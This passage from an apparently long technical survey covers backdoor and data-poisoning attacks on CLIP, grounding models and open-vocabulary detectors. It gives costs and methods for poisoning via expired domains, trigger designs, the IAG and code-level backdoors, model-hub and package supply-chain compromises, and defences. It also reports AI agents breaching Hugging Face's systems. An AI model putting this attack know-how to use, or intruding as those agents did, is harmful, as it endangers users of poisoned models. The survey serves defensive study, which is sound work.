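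They also tried to make the model misclassify one particular image without a trigger, and three poisoned pairs were enough for a 40% success rate. But the attacker must know the exact image in advance, and a camera on a car or robot never takes the same photograph twice, so the figure of 300 is more relevant to detectors.

Even 300 poisoned pairs may be too few for a trigger whose position varies. With 75 pairs, a trigger that was always in the same corner had a clear effect, while one in random positions had almost none. Above 300 pairs, random placement became much more effective, and the trigger then worked anywhere in the image. An attacker using a sticker on a vehicle would want random placement, because the sticker can appear anywhere in the frame.

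The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. If that held for 400 million pairs, an attacker would need to poison only 0.000075% of them. However, Carlini and Terzis did not test datasets larger than 3 million pairs in this experiment. The effect of 75 poisoned pairs weakened in datasets of more than a million, so 300 would presumably also become too few at some point.

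Huang and colleagues repeated the attack at 0.01% and got an ASR of 100%. They wrote the false captions from templates like those in the zero-shot test, which probably explains part of the difference. Less conspicuous triggers, such as a colour filter or a slight warping of the image, needed ten times as many poisoned pairs. When they replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer, the checkerboard patch also needed 0.1%. The often-quoted 0.01% is therefore the rate for a conspicuous checkerboard patch on a ResNet image encoder.

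### Buying expired domains

These experiments assume that the attacker can get false pairs into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can do this by buying expired domains in the dataset's list of links and serving different images from the old addresses.

| Dataset | Links | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
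| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost no more than $60 a year. Huang and colleagues misquote this figure as $10. For CC3M, $1,000 buys control of at least 2,600 images, almost nine times the number used in the backdoor experiment.

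The attacker can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list. This is only a modest obstacle, because the attacker can buy domains whose images already have captions that name the target. An address that once showed a banana then shows a street with a checkerboard, which gives the same false pair as before. However, enough suitable captions must belong to domains that are for sale.

Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning under this restriction on LAION-400M. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced 1,000 images, all on domains they could have bought for $1,000, and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack changed the classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. In a similar test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Each test targeted a single known image, so neither shows that a backdoor trigger would work at this scale. One probably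 would, since 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images, but this is an inference.

This attack only affects people who download the data after the attacker buys the domains. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks, which they defined as domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in CC3M, which belonged to a domain reseller and served advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

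Dataset maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image so that download software can reject any file that has changed. The maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M and several LAION datasets began doing this after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. But websites often resize and re-encode images, so strict checking also rejects harmless changes. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched the original file. Users who enforced the check would lose about 60% of the available images, which gives them a good reason to leave it off. Hashes also can't help if an image was already malicious when the maintainer computed its hash.

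### Triggers in the text

Someone who publishes new web pages controls both the images and the captions, but can't be sure that a dataset will include those pages. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this control over captions to put the trigger in the text. They point out that cropping and compression can damage a trigger in an image, while a caption usually survives intact.

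Yao and colleagues used the rare word "zx" as their trigger. They paired each of 20 photographs of boats with five captions about other things and added "zx" to every caption, making 100 poisoned pairs in a million. They selected captions whose background details suited the false pairing and generated more in the same style. After training, a search for an unrelated caption plus "zx" returned a boat as the top result 92.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% when the captions were chosen at random. An ordinary-looking sentence, "Please return high-quality results", worked as a trigger 98.7% of the time.

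To use a text trigger against a detector, an attacker has to get it into the prompt, which the user or the user's software writes. This makes it a different threat from a visual trigger such as a sticker on a car. It could matter where strangers write the prompts, as in a public image-search service, but not for a camera that always runs the same list of class names.

### Why poisoned pairs stand out

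The low poisoning rate that makes the attack easier to carry out also makes it easier to detect. Huang and colleagues train a CLIP model on the suspect data, then compare each image's vector with those of other images and captions in a random batch of 2,048. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. Images with the trigger lie in a region of the vector space that clean images don't occupy, so a triggered image is usually the only one from its batch in that region.

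One of their measures, the simplified local outlier factor, puts a number on this isolation:

SLOF(q) = average of d(q) / d(o) over the k nearest neighbours o of q

Here d is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k set to 16. If d is 0.9 for a triggered image and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5. An ordinary image scores about 1. A refinement called DAO also adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

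With the checkerboard trigger and a ResNet-50, DAO ranked a poisoned pair above a clean one 99.9% of the time. It did worse with a vision transformer, and worst (71%) when the attacker added the trigger only to images whose captions already named the target. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet, then training any model on the remainder.

They discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained. The checkerboard's ASR fell from 100% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. A colour-filter trigger still worked 9.6% of the time, and a combination of three triggers with different targets worked 15% of the time. The method discarded about 230,000 clean pairs to remove about 230 poisoned ones, although discarding 1% was enough for the checkerboard.

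Scoring the 2.3 million CC3M pairs whose links had not expired takes 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. This excludes training the first CLIP model, which takes about 100 GPU-hours. Anyone who cleans a dataset this way has to train twice, which adds little compute for CC3M but could add a lot for a dataset with hundreds of millions of pairs.

Other defences change the training. RoCLIP often pairs an image with the most similar caption from a pool instead of its own, which breaks up false pairs. SafeCLIP first trains each encoder separately, then sorts the pairs into safe and risky. CleanCLIP repairs a finished model by tuning its two encoders separately on clean data. In Huang and colleagues' tests, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both stopped the checkerboard trigger, but the colour filter trigger still had an ASR of 54.5% against SafeCLIP, and RoCLIP reduced clean accuracy from 17.0% to 12.8%.

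SafeCLIP, a defence introduced in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), assumes that a backdoor attacker controls at most 0.15% of the data. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.5% of CC3M, 50 times the rate in the original backdoor result, and compared how several defences performed against nine attacks. They also introduced a filter, CASCADE, which predicts a text vector from each image, flags captions that don't match it, and then looks for other captions that resemble the flagged ones.

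| Defence | Mean ASR | Highest ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.4% | 100% | 58.9% |
| CleanCLIP | 19.7% | 89.6% | 54.3% |
| RoCLIP | 7.3% | 47.2% | 45.1% |
| DAO filtering | 3.7% | 11.6% | 56.1% |
| InverTune | 0.5% | 1.4% | 55.9% |
| CASCADE | 0.1% | 0.8% | 58.2% |

The accuracies are far higher than Huang and colleagues' 17%, so these models probably started from weights that OpenAI had trained on much more data. The table may therefore be better evidence about poisoning an existing model than about poisoning one trained from scratch.

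CleanCLIP and RoCLIP both did worst against an optimised trigger from another attack called BadCLIP, unrelated to Bai and colleagues' attack on prompts. Chen and colleagues also attacked CASCADE with full knowledge of how it works, using an optimised trigger and more varied captions. To catch every poisoned pair, the filter then had to discard 11.4% of the clean data instead of 5.8%.

Text triggers are harder to stop. With the sentence trigger, Yao and colleagues still got a boat as the top result 91% of the time under RoCLIP, 87% under CleanCLIP and 61% under SafeCLIP. They say they bypassed all three defenses, but SafeCLIP cut the success rate of the "zx" trigger from 93% to 30%.

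### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran their filter on unpoisoned CC3M and looked through the highest-scoring images. Many were placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of these, about 0.03% of the dataset and more than twice the 300 poisoned pairs in the first backdoor experiment.

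To test whether this was an accidental backdoor, they searched for a small pattern that would make a CLIP model match any image with that caption. They found one for their own model that worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images. A pattern found the same way for OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 model, trained on Conceptual 12M, worked 98.9% of the time.

To check whether a search like this would find a strong pattern for any caption, they repeated it on their own model for "a photo of great white shark". Two attempts gave patterns that worked 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of one of the cakes and the shark search started from random pixels. A pattern that looks like a cake might also legitimately match a caption about a cake. Still, the near-total success of the cake search suggests that a few hundred repetitive images taught both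 models an unusually strong association, and that the data's curators missed those images.

### Are zero-shot models more exposed?

Backdoor poisoning may be a serious risk for open-vocabulary object detectors because their pre-training data is unreviewed, attacks can work when only a small share of that data is poisoned, many products reuse the same model, and there is no fixed list of classes to audit.

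The point about unreviewed data is strong for CLIP. As Carlini and Terzis argue, someone poisoning a hand-labelled dataset has to get past a human reviewer, while the automatic cleaning of web data mainly removes noise and duplicates. An attacker can evade an exact-duplicate check by adding faint noise to each copy of an image. The point is weaker for detectors such as YOLO-World and YOLOE, which learn mostly from labelled images.

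Carlini and Terzis compare their 0.01% poisoning rate with about 1% for attacks on ordinary classifiers, but those attacks keep the labels correct. The gap is smaller in a fairer comparison, with attackers who can also mislabel images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, found that poisoning 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,300 images, gave a patch trigger an ASR of 82% in classification. That is roughly four times as many images as in the CLIP attack, with a higher success rate. The main advantage of targeting CLIP is that an attacker can get false labels into the training data.

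According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), CLIP typically serves as a frozen component of other systems, whose defenders often can't inspect its weights. But a backdoor in CLIP does not necessarily carry over to those systems. Carlini and Terzis trained a simple classifier on the vectors from their poisoned encoders and found, for reasons they could not explain, that the backdoor could fail on this classifier even when it worked on the zero-shot one.

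The lack of a class list is a problem for an auditor, because nobody would have thought to try the birthday-cake caption. Huang and colleagues found that caption in the data before searching for the trigger.

An attacker gains little from a target phrase that no user types. If a trigger makes a dog resemble a banana and the prompt is "cat. dog. horse.", the detector can't label the dog a banana. It might still miss the dog if the trigger also pulls the dog's vector away from the word "dog". Auditing only the words users type would therefore catch triggers that cause false labels but could overlook those that make objects go undetected.

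### From a web page to a detector

A detector could inherit a backdoor from a poisoned CLIP model, depending on which encoder it reuses. Carlini and Terzis designed their captions to put the backdoor in the image encoder. OWL-ViT builds on a CLIP image encoder and might inherit such a backdoor, unless further training on labelled boxes removed it. YOLOE takes only its text encoder from MobileCLIP, so poisoning MobileCLIP with a checkerboard trigger should have little effect on it, although a text trigger like "zx" might work.

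Grounding DINO and GLIP both use BERT as their text encoder. BERT learned from text alone, so the CLIP results do not carry over directly. But Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words in BERT's training set, can also be poisoned. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker who timed edits to land just before Wikipedia's regular snapshots could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. However, new edits can't alter the BERT checkpoint that Grounding DINO already contains, and poisoned text alone would not teach a model to react to a sticker.

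The closest experiment on the image side used a closed-set detector. Liu, Zhang and colleagues poisoned a ResNet-50 while it learned to classify ImageNet, then froze it and trained a Faster R-CNN detector on top, aiming to make the detector report a banana when it saw the trigger. An ordinary patch trigger with a 10% poisoning rate worked on 99.99% of images in classification but only 0.03% in detection. The researchers suggest that the classifier had learned to associate the target with the trigger and its background together, which doesn't carry over to a detector that judges small regions.

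They then designed a trigger for the purpose, with the texture of bananas, and trained the classifier on the trigger alone against a white background. At a poisoning rate of only 0.1%, the trigger made the detector report a banana 88.2% of the time. On COCO, triggers for four classes succeeded 87% to 99% of the time.

The tables don't include results for the same triggers on a clean model, which a banana-textured patch might also fool. Freezing the ResNet also helped the attacker, because further training could have weakened the backdoor. Even so, the experiment shows that a backdoor that works in classification can be useless in detection unless the attacker plans for the change of task.

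The remaining route is through web captions for which another model has drawn boxes. GLIP's developers trained a first version on human labels and used it to draw boxes for phrases in millions of web captions. OWLv2 learned from boxes that OWL-ViT had drawn in a similar way. Raj and Arora attacked the MMDetection version of Grounding DINO, which is trained partly on GRIT. GRIT takes its images and captions from COYO-700M and LAION-2B, and its boxes from GLIP. An attacker can therefore buy some of the domains that GRIT depends on.

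The false pairs that work on CLIP would mostly fail here. If an image of a street with a checkerboard had a caption about a banana, the labelling software would use GLIP to look for a banana in the image. GLIP would normally find none, so there would be no banana box to learn from.

An attacker could get past this step by putting the trigger on pictures of real bananas. Huang and colleagues used this approach on CLIP and got an ASR of 95% with a ResNet, but only 19% with a vision transformer. An attacker could also optimise the trigger against GLIP's public weights, so that GLIP labels the patch as a banana and passes the error on. This second attack is a conjecture, though it needs only known techniques.

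No published experiment appears to have traced poisoned web data through to an open-vocabulary detector and measured the trigger's effect. The birthday cakes would be an easy first test. If YOLO-World's 246,000 images from CC3M are a random sample, about 85 of them are these cakes. Their captions are true, so a model drawing boxes would not reject them for a mismatch between image and caption. Researchers could paste Huang and colleagues' recovered pattern onto ordinary photographs and prompt YOLO-World to detect birthday cakes. This would show whether the association carried over to the detector, as long as they also tried the pattern on a detector that was never trained on CC3M.

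## A downloaded grounding model that points to whatever the attacker names

An attacker who publishes their own backdoored checkpoint does not have to get false captions past a labelling step. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such a checkpoint in *IAG* for visual grounding, the task of locating the one object that a phrase describes. When the trigger is present, the model ignores the user's phrase and boxes an object the attacker has named, which can differ between images. *IAG* appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026.

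The models in these experiments write boxes as text. If a user asks for the bread in a photograph, the model writes "bread" and then four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box, on a scale from 0 to 1000. In an image 640 pixels wide, a left edge at pixel 320 becomes 500. The model generates these numbers one token at a time, as it does words, so the attacker has to change which numbers it gives the highest probability.

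Li and colleagues did not attack Grounding DINO or any other detector that scores regions against words. A similar attack on such a detector would have to raise the score of the attacker's chosen region for whatever word the user typed.

### Why a fixed trigger and a fixed target are not enough

TrAP associates a patch with a single word, "bus". In grounding, requests vary from "boy left" to "wishlist icon", and most images contain no bus to point to. The attacker may also want to name objects absent from the training data. When Li and colleagues tried existing backdoors with a single fixed target, the attack success rate was close to zero.

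An attacker could instead train a separate trigger for each target. Li and colleagues adapted three existing backdoors for vision-language models to do this. For each new target, they used the trigger whose training target was closest in meaning, according to a model that compares sentences. On RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each identify one object, the best of the three had an ASR of 47.8%, compared with 66.9% for IAG.

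So fixed triggers are less effective, but still quite useful to an attacker. They were also about ten times slower to run. Li and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble telling apart many meaningless, randomly coloured patches. The lookup is also limited, because a trigger trained for "girl right" works poorly when the attacker wants the girl in the middle.

### How the generator encodes a description

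IAG replaces the list of triggers with a small network that makes a new one for each image. The network is a U-Net, which shrinks an image through several layers and then enlarges it again, reusing detail from the earlier layers. Its inputs are the image x and the attacker's description of the target, such as "blue car". The embedding layer of a clean model with the same architecture turns the description into vectors z, and the U-Net takes these in through attention while it enlarges the image. Its output is a greyish pattern the size of the whole image, which the attacker adds to the original:

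triggered image = x + G(x, z)

To make the training data, Li and colleagues start from images with several labelled objects. In one of their examples, the user asks for the "right man" and the generator receives "blue car". The answer that the model learns to give is "blue car" with the car's coordinates. They treat 5% of the images like this and leave the rest with correct answers. The loss is:

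L = L_clean + L_poisoned + β (L_pixel + 0.05 · L_LPIPS)

L_clean and L_poisoned are the ordinary next-token losses on clean and poisoned examples. L_pixel is the average change in pixel values, and L_LPIPS estimates how different the original and altered images would look to a person. The model and the generator train together, so the generator learns to produce patterns the model can detect, while the model gets better at detecting them. Training them one after the other reduced the attack success rate on RefCOCO from 66.9% to 50.1%.

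The weight β sets how faint the pattern is. At the chosen value of 0.5, colour values typically change by about 6 levels on the 0–255 scale. Li and colleagues use a rule of thumb about image quality, not tests with viewers, to infer that people would not notice the change. Raising β to 1 makes the pattern fainter but lowers the ASR on RefCOCO to 48.7%.

They also derive a lower bound on how far a trigger of size ε shifts the model towards the attacker's answer:

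Δ_attacked ≥ Δ_clean + m·ε·γ − C·ε²

Here Δ is the log-odds of the attacker's answer against all others, and the attack succeeds when Δ_attacked is at least zero. The constant m measures how strongly a trigger moves the model's internal representation, γ measures how well that movement lines up with the direction that favours the attacker's answer, and C is the error from treating the model as locally linear. The bound predicts that strengthening the trigger helps the attack only up to a point. The experiments are consistent with this, since lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 strengthened the trigger but left the ASR on RefCOCO at 66.2%. However, the proof assumes that the trigger usually moves the representation in a direction that favours the attacker's answer, which is most of what the proof should establish.

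In one ablation, Li and colleagues gave the model the pattern without the photograph, and it still boxed the attacker's object 63.0% of the time. Since the model had no photograph to search, the pattern must carry information about where the object is, perhaps as an outline of the scene. The generator might therefore be finding the object itself and passing its position to the model.

The pattern does not have to be made from the image, though. Imperio, an earlier method that Li and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, makes its pattern from the description alone. Its ASR on RefCOCO was 65.5%, almost as high as IAG's. A backdoored model can therefore learn to extract a description from a pattern and find the object on its own.

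### Results on three models and five datasets

Li and colleagues attacked the general chat model LLaVA-v1.5-7B and two models already trained for grounding, InternVL-2.5-8B and Ferret-7B. They used RefCOCO, the related sets RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, the captioned photographs of Flickr30k Entities, and web-page screenshots from ShowUI. An attack on a photograph succeeds if the model's box has an IoU above 0.5 with the attacker's target. An attack on a screenshot succeeds if the centre of the box falls inside the target. The table gives the ASR, followed in brackets by the accuracy of the backdoored and the clean model on clean images.

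| Dataset | InternVL-2.5-8B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Ferret-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefCOCO | 66.9% (89.5 / 90.3) | 58.9% (80.7 / 82.1) | 48.9% (85.3 / 87.5) |
| RefCOCO+ | 68.1% (84.1 / 85.2) | 54.7% (71.4 / 69.6) | 40.7% (78.5 / 80.8) |
| RefCOCOg | 50.2% (84.6 / 86.7) | 47.3% (77.6 / 78.0) | 35.3% (81.7 / 83.9) |
| Flickr30k Entities | 45.8% (80.3 / 81.9) | 40.0% (73.2 / 75.4) | 53.8% (77.5 / 80.4) |
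| ShowUI (web pages) | 32.3% (75.7 / 76.7) | 25.7% (61.0 / 63.7) | 34.7% (77.7 / 79.0) |

These rates are lower than the near-perfect ones for attacks on CLIP, but the task is harder. The clean InternVL model finds an object on RefCOCO 90.3% of the time when the user asks for it. An attack can hardly do better, so 66.9% is about three quarters of the practical maximum. On web pages, the attack on the same model succeeds 32.3% of the time, about two fifths of the practical maximum of 76.7%. A page can contain hundreds of buttons and links, and the pattern apparently conveys the attacker's choice among them much less reliably than it conveys "hamburger".

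Most of the benefit comes from putting the description into the trigger, and less from the U-Net. Imperio slightly outperformed IAG on RefCOCOg with InternVL, 52.4% to 50.2%. IAG's more elaborate generator matters most on crowded images such as the web pages, where Imperio reached only 16.0% with the same model.

On clean images, the backdoored models are at most 3 points less accurate than the clean ones. A user who also tested other skills might notice a slightly larger gap. On MMBench, a broad set of questions about images, the backdoored InternVL scored 78.4, compared with 82.7 for the clean model. But tuning a model on one narrow task often reduces its general ability somewhat, so this drop would not prove tampering.

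Lowering the poisoning rate from 5% to 1% reduced the ASR by only about 5 points. Being able to poison so few images is less useful to an attacker who runs the training, and can poison as many as they like, than to one who can only slip images into another party's training set. IAG in its full form does not suit the second attacker, because the generator and the model have to train together.

The low rate fits other evidence that triggers spread over the whole image are easy to learn. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on image captioning and question answering but not grounding, trained LLaVA to refuse requests whenever a trigger appeared, at a poisoning rate of about 1%. A faint picture blended over the entire image worked 97.3% of the time, while the benchmark's standard patch-style attack never worked. On Qwen2.5-VL, the blended picture worked 64.3% of the time and the patch-style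 attack 5.2%.

### Defences against the image-wide trigger

Li and colleagues tried eight defences on the backdoored InternVL model. The table shows the RefCOCO results for those that someone who had downloaded the checkpoint could use.

| Defence | ASR | Accuracy on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| Mean filter (blurs the image slightly) | 67.2% | 88.8% |
| Median filter | 66.9% | 89.1% |
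| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Further training on clean data | 63.6% | 88.8% |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 66.2% | 89.5% |
| PAR (retraining designed to remove backdoors from CLIP) | 66.1% | 88.8% |

The other two defenses, Spectral Signature and Beatrix, also failed, but they are poorly suited to this situation. Spectral Signature searches the training data for poisoned examples, and someone who downloads a checkpoint normally doesn't have that data. Beatrix compares examples within each class, but grounding has no fixed classes.

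JPEG compression discards fine detail, where one would expect a faint pattern to be. It had the largest effect of the eight, yet the attack still worked on more than half of the images. Li and colleagues stress that it also lowered clean accuracy on RefCOCO by 14.5 points. That loss is surprisingly large for quality 75, a common setting for photographs on the web. On RefCOCOg, the same compression lowered clean accuracy by only 2.6 points and reduced the ASR from 50.2% to 41.4%. Compression may therefore harm accuracy less than the RefCOCO result suggests, but it does not stop the attack on either dataset.

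A much simpler check might work against IAG as published: comparing the object named in the model's answer with the one named in the request. In the training data, the answer to a triggered image names the attacker's object, so a user who asks for the man on the right gets back "blue car" with the car's coordinates. Software that reads only the coordinates would miss the mismatch. Li and colleagues did not test this check, and an attacker could probably defeat it by training the model to repeat the user's phrase in front of the wrong coordinates.

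### What the attacker needs at run time

The generator takes the finished image as input and changes nearly every pixel, so the attacker has to alter the image file before the model receives it. They do not need the user's request or the weights of the backdoored model, and the extra step takes at most 60 milliseconds. The attack depends on the backdoor. A generator trained the same way against a clean InternVL model succeeded on only 4.2% of RefCOCO images.

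The generator can only add its pattern to an existing picture, so the attack cannot use a sticker on a real object. Li and colleagues describe some tests as real-world because they used their own phone photographs and screenshots, but the generator still added the pattern afterward. They show these cases as examples and give no success rate.

An attacker could use this against services that accept images from strangers. For example, a seller could upload a product photo containing the trigger to a marketplace that uses a grounding model to crop pictures, or someone could plant images with the trigger in a collection that a company labels automatically.

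Li and colleagues' main example is a computer-use agent that clicks an advertisement or a malicious link because the web page contains a trigger. This is plausible but harder than their experiment, in which the generator had the complete screenshot. The owner of a page controls its content, but not the window size, scroll position or browser toolbar, which also affect the agent's screenshot.

For a camera on a robot or a vehicle, the attacker would need software between the camera and the model. Someone with that access could often rewrite the model's answer directly, without a backdoor. IAG is most useful to an attacker who can supply images but cannot tamper with the system that processes them.

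### The Ultralytics compromise

The attack also requires people to download and use the attacker's model. No public incident seems to have involved a backdoored detector checkpoint, but attackers have compromised software used to run detectors. Ultralytics publishes a Python package that many developers use to train and run YOLO detectors, including YOLO-World and YOLOE. In December 2024, four releases of the package contained malicious code.

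PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reconstructs how this happened. PyPI is the public index from which Python users install packages. Ultralytics built its releases automatically on GitHub, and the attacker tampered with a cache of files that the build reused. The project's build system then packaged the malicious code and published it as an ordinary release. In a second round, the attacker used an old, unrevoked access token to upload packages directly to PyPI.

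The first malicious version of the Ultralytics package, 8.3.41, went up on the evening of 4 December and stayed available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The next version, also malicious, was available for an hour, and two more followed on 7 December. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the code installed a cryptocurrency miner on victims' machines.

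A package can carry an attestation, a signed record of the source code and build process that produced it. The first two malicious releases had valid attestations because the project's real build process had produced them. These records let investigators rule out a stolen password and look for the fault in the source code or the build. The later releases had no attestations and matched no activity in the source code, so a tool that required attestations would have rejected them. PyPI notes that installation tools did not yet check for attestations. Ultralytics has since split its publishing process into separate stages.

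None of this changed a detector's weights. An attacker with the same access could have made the package download a backdoored checkpoint instead of the official one, and the backdoor would have been much harder to notice than a mining program that takes up the processor.

### Borrowed names on model hubs

Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by its name alone, in the form "author/model". Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model at the same address. Programs that still use that address then fetch the new model.

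The danger is greatest when the original author has moved a model to a new account before deleting the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working and users have no reason to update it. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same code fetches the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano found such names in thousands of open-source projects and in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They took over one name listed in each catalogue and uploaded a model with hidden code, which gave them remote access to the machine that ran it. Google now scans for orphaned models every day and blocks their deployment. Users can protect themselves by asking for a specific version of a model, identified by a code that changes whenever the files do.

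An attacker can also imitate a name instead of inheriting it. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and topped Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Its instructions told users to run a script that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed two automatic patterns. Popularity on a hub is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

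The hub is also a target. In July 2026, intruders entered Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset and collected internal credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they altered any public model. OpenAI acknowledged that the intruders were AI agents running on its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An intruder able to overwrite public files could replace a popular checkpoint without changing its name or author.

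### Backdoors in the model's own code

A model consists of weights and code that specifies how to combine them. Standard libraries include this code for well-established models, but publishers of newer models often supply it alongside the weights, and users have to set an option called trust_remote_code to let it run. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in publisher-supplied code without poisoning any data or doing any training.

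Their trigger is a word in the user's request. Language models represent each token as a whole number, and the added code compares every token z with the number τ of the trigger:

T = max over tokens of σ(100 · (0.5 − |z − τ|))

Here σ is the sigmoid function. If a token matches, the argument is 50 and T is almost exactly 1. If none does, the difference is at least 1, the argument is −50 or lower, and T is almost exactly 0. The code then adds T · s to the model's internal representation at one layer, so the model behaves normally unless the trigger appears.

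The vector s determines what the backdoor does. To make the model refuse requests, Briglia and colleagues averaged its internal representations separately over 32 prompts it refused and 32 harmless ones, then scaled up the difference. With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL refused every question in two test sets, and LLaVA refused at least 98.7%. With other vectors, the models called harmful images harmless or named BMW as the maker of other companies' cars. The trigger detector has no trainable parts, so tuning the model further does not weaken it.

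Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models. In the first round, which did not mention security, 8 preferred the backdoored version of one model, and 10 preferred the backdoored version of the other. Then the researchers warned them that a backdoor might be present and described how it would behave. One person found it, in one of the two models. The practitioners had only five extra minutes, but they had just four files to read, whereas a real user would have to find the right file first.

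Automatic monitoring worked better. Adding s makes the representation change abruptly between two layers, so Briglia and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on the similarity between consecutive layers' representations for clean inputs. On Qwen3-VL, it flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones. On BLIP, a model they used for image search, it flagged 92.4% of triggered prompts and about 10% of clean ones. It is unknown whether the detector would catch IAG's image trigger.

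Li and colleagues did not test detectors or grounding. The attack should carry over in principle, because a detector with a text encoder also turns its prompt into tokens. The attacker would have to get the trigger word into the prompt, as with text triggers for CLIP, but the added code could instead look for a pattern of pixels. Hugging Face's standard library already includes the code for Grounding DINO, so a request to enable `trust_remote_code` for a copy of that model should raise suspicion. InternVL3, a successor to the model that Li and colleagues attacked, does need the option, so the same request would not warn its users.

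### What signatures and safe file formats catch

Malicious code can do anything the user's account can do, such as stealing passwords, while malicious weights are only numbers and can only change the model's output. Checks designed to catch malicious code often miss malicious weights, and vice versa.

Older PyTorch checkpoints use a Python format called pickle, which can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. The safetensors format stores only numbers and basic descriptions of them. PyTorch's weights_only option gives similar protection by refusing to load anything else from a pickle file. Ultralytics' *New Release* describes changes that let the company's training checkpoints load with this option. Safetensors and weights_only stop code hidden in a checkpoint, but they don't stop IAG, whose weights are valid numbers.

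A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It helps detect tampering with another publisher's model, but a malicious publisher can sign their own backdoored model.

| What the attacker changes | Signature or attestation | Weights-only file format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A package, through its real build process | Valid | No protection |
| A package, with a leftover access token | Missing, which reveals the attack if anyone checks | No protection |
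| Code hidden in their own checkpoint file | Valid | Blocks the code |
| Architecture code published with their own model | Valid | No protection, because the code is in a separate file |
| The weights of their own model, as in IAG | Valid | No protection |

IAG's attacker can present the backdoored checkpoint as a version of InternVL tuned for grounding, which it is. Comparing its hash with that of the official release would expose a backdoored copy passed off as the original, but users expect a tuned model's hash to differ. The checkpoint's accuracy on clean images would also support the attacker's description.

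Criminals have so far had good reasons to prefer malicious code, because a password stealer is useful to them on any machine that runs it, while a grounding backdoor is useful only if the victim uses the model in a system to which the attacker can send images. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a weight backdoor leaves no suspicious process or network traffic for a security company to find. A user who only needs the original model can largely avoid the risk by downloading a specific version from the developer's account, but one who needs a tuned version has to trust whoever tuned it or do the tuning themselves.

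## Adversarial patches: attacks on a detector nobody has tampered with

A user who downloads a detector's official weights avoids most of the backdoors described so far, but not adversarial patches. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World are both free to download, so an attacker can compute a patch against the same model the victim runs, print it, and put it in front of the camera.

Liang and colleagues trained a separate patch against each of eleven models: three closed-set detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors, and five small vision-language models that write box coordinates as text. Each patch was meant to stop the model from locating the person wearing it.

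### Training a patch to hide a person

In each training step, software pastes a square patch onto the middle of a person in a photograph, runs the model, and adjusts the patch's pixels to lower a score. It also rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees and varies its brightness by up to 10%, so that the patch does not depend on one exact appearance. The loss is:

L = L_s + 0.01 · L_print + 0.01 · L_smooth

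L_print penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and L_smooth penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. L_s is the attack loss, and its form depends on how the model outputs person detections.

| Model type | L_s | What training lowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-set detector | max over k of z_k | The highest "person" confidence z of any candidate box k |
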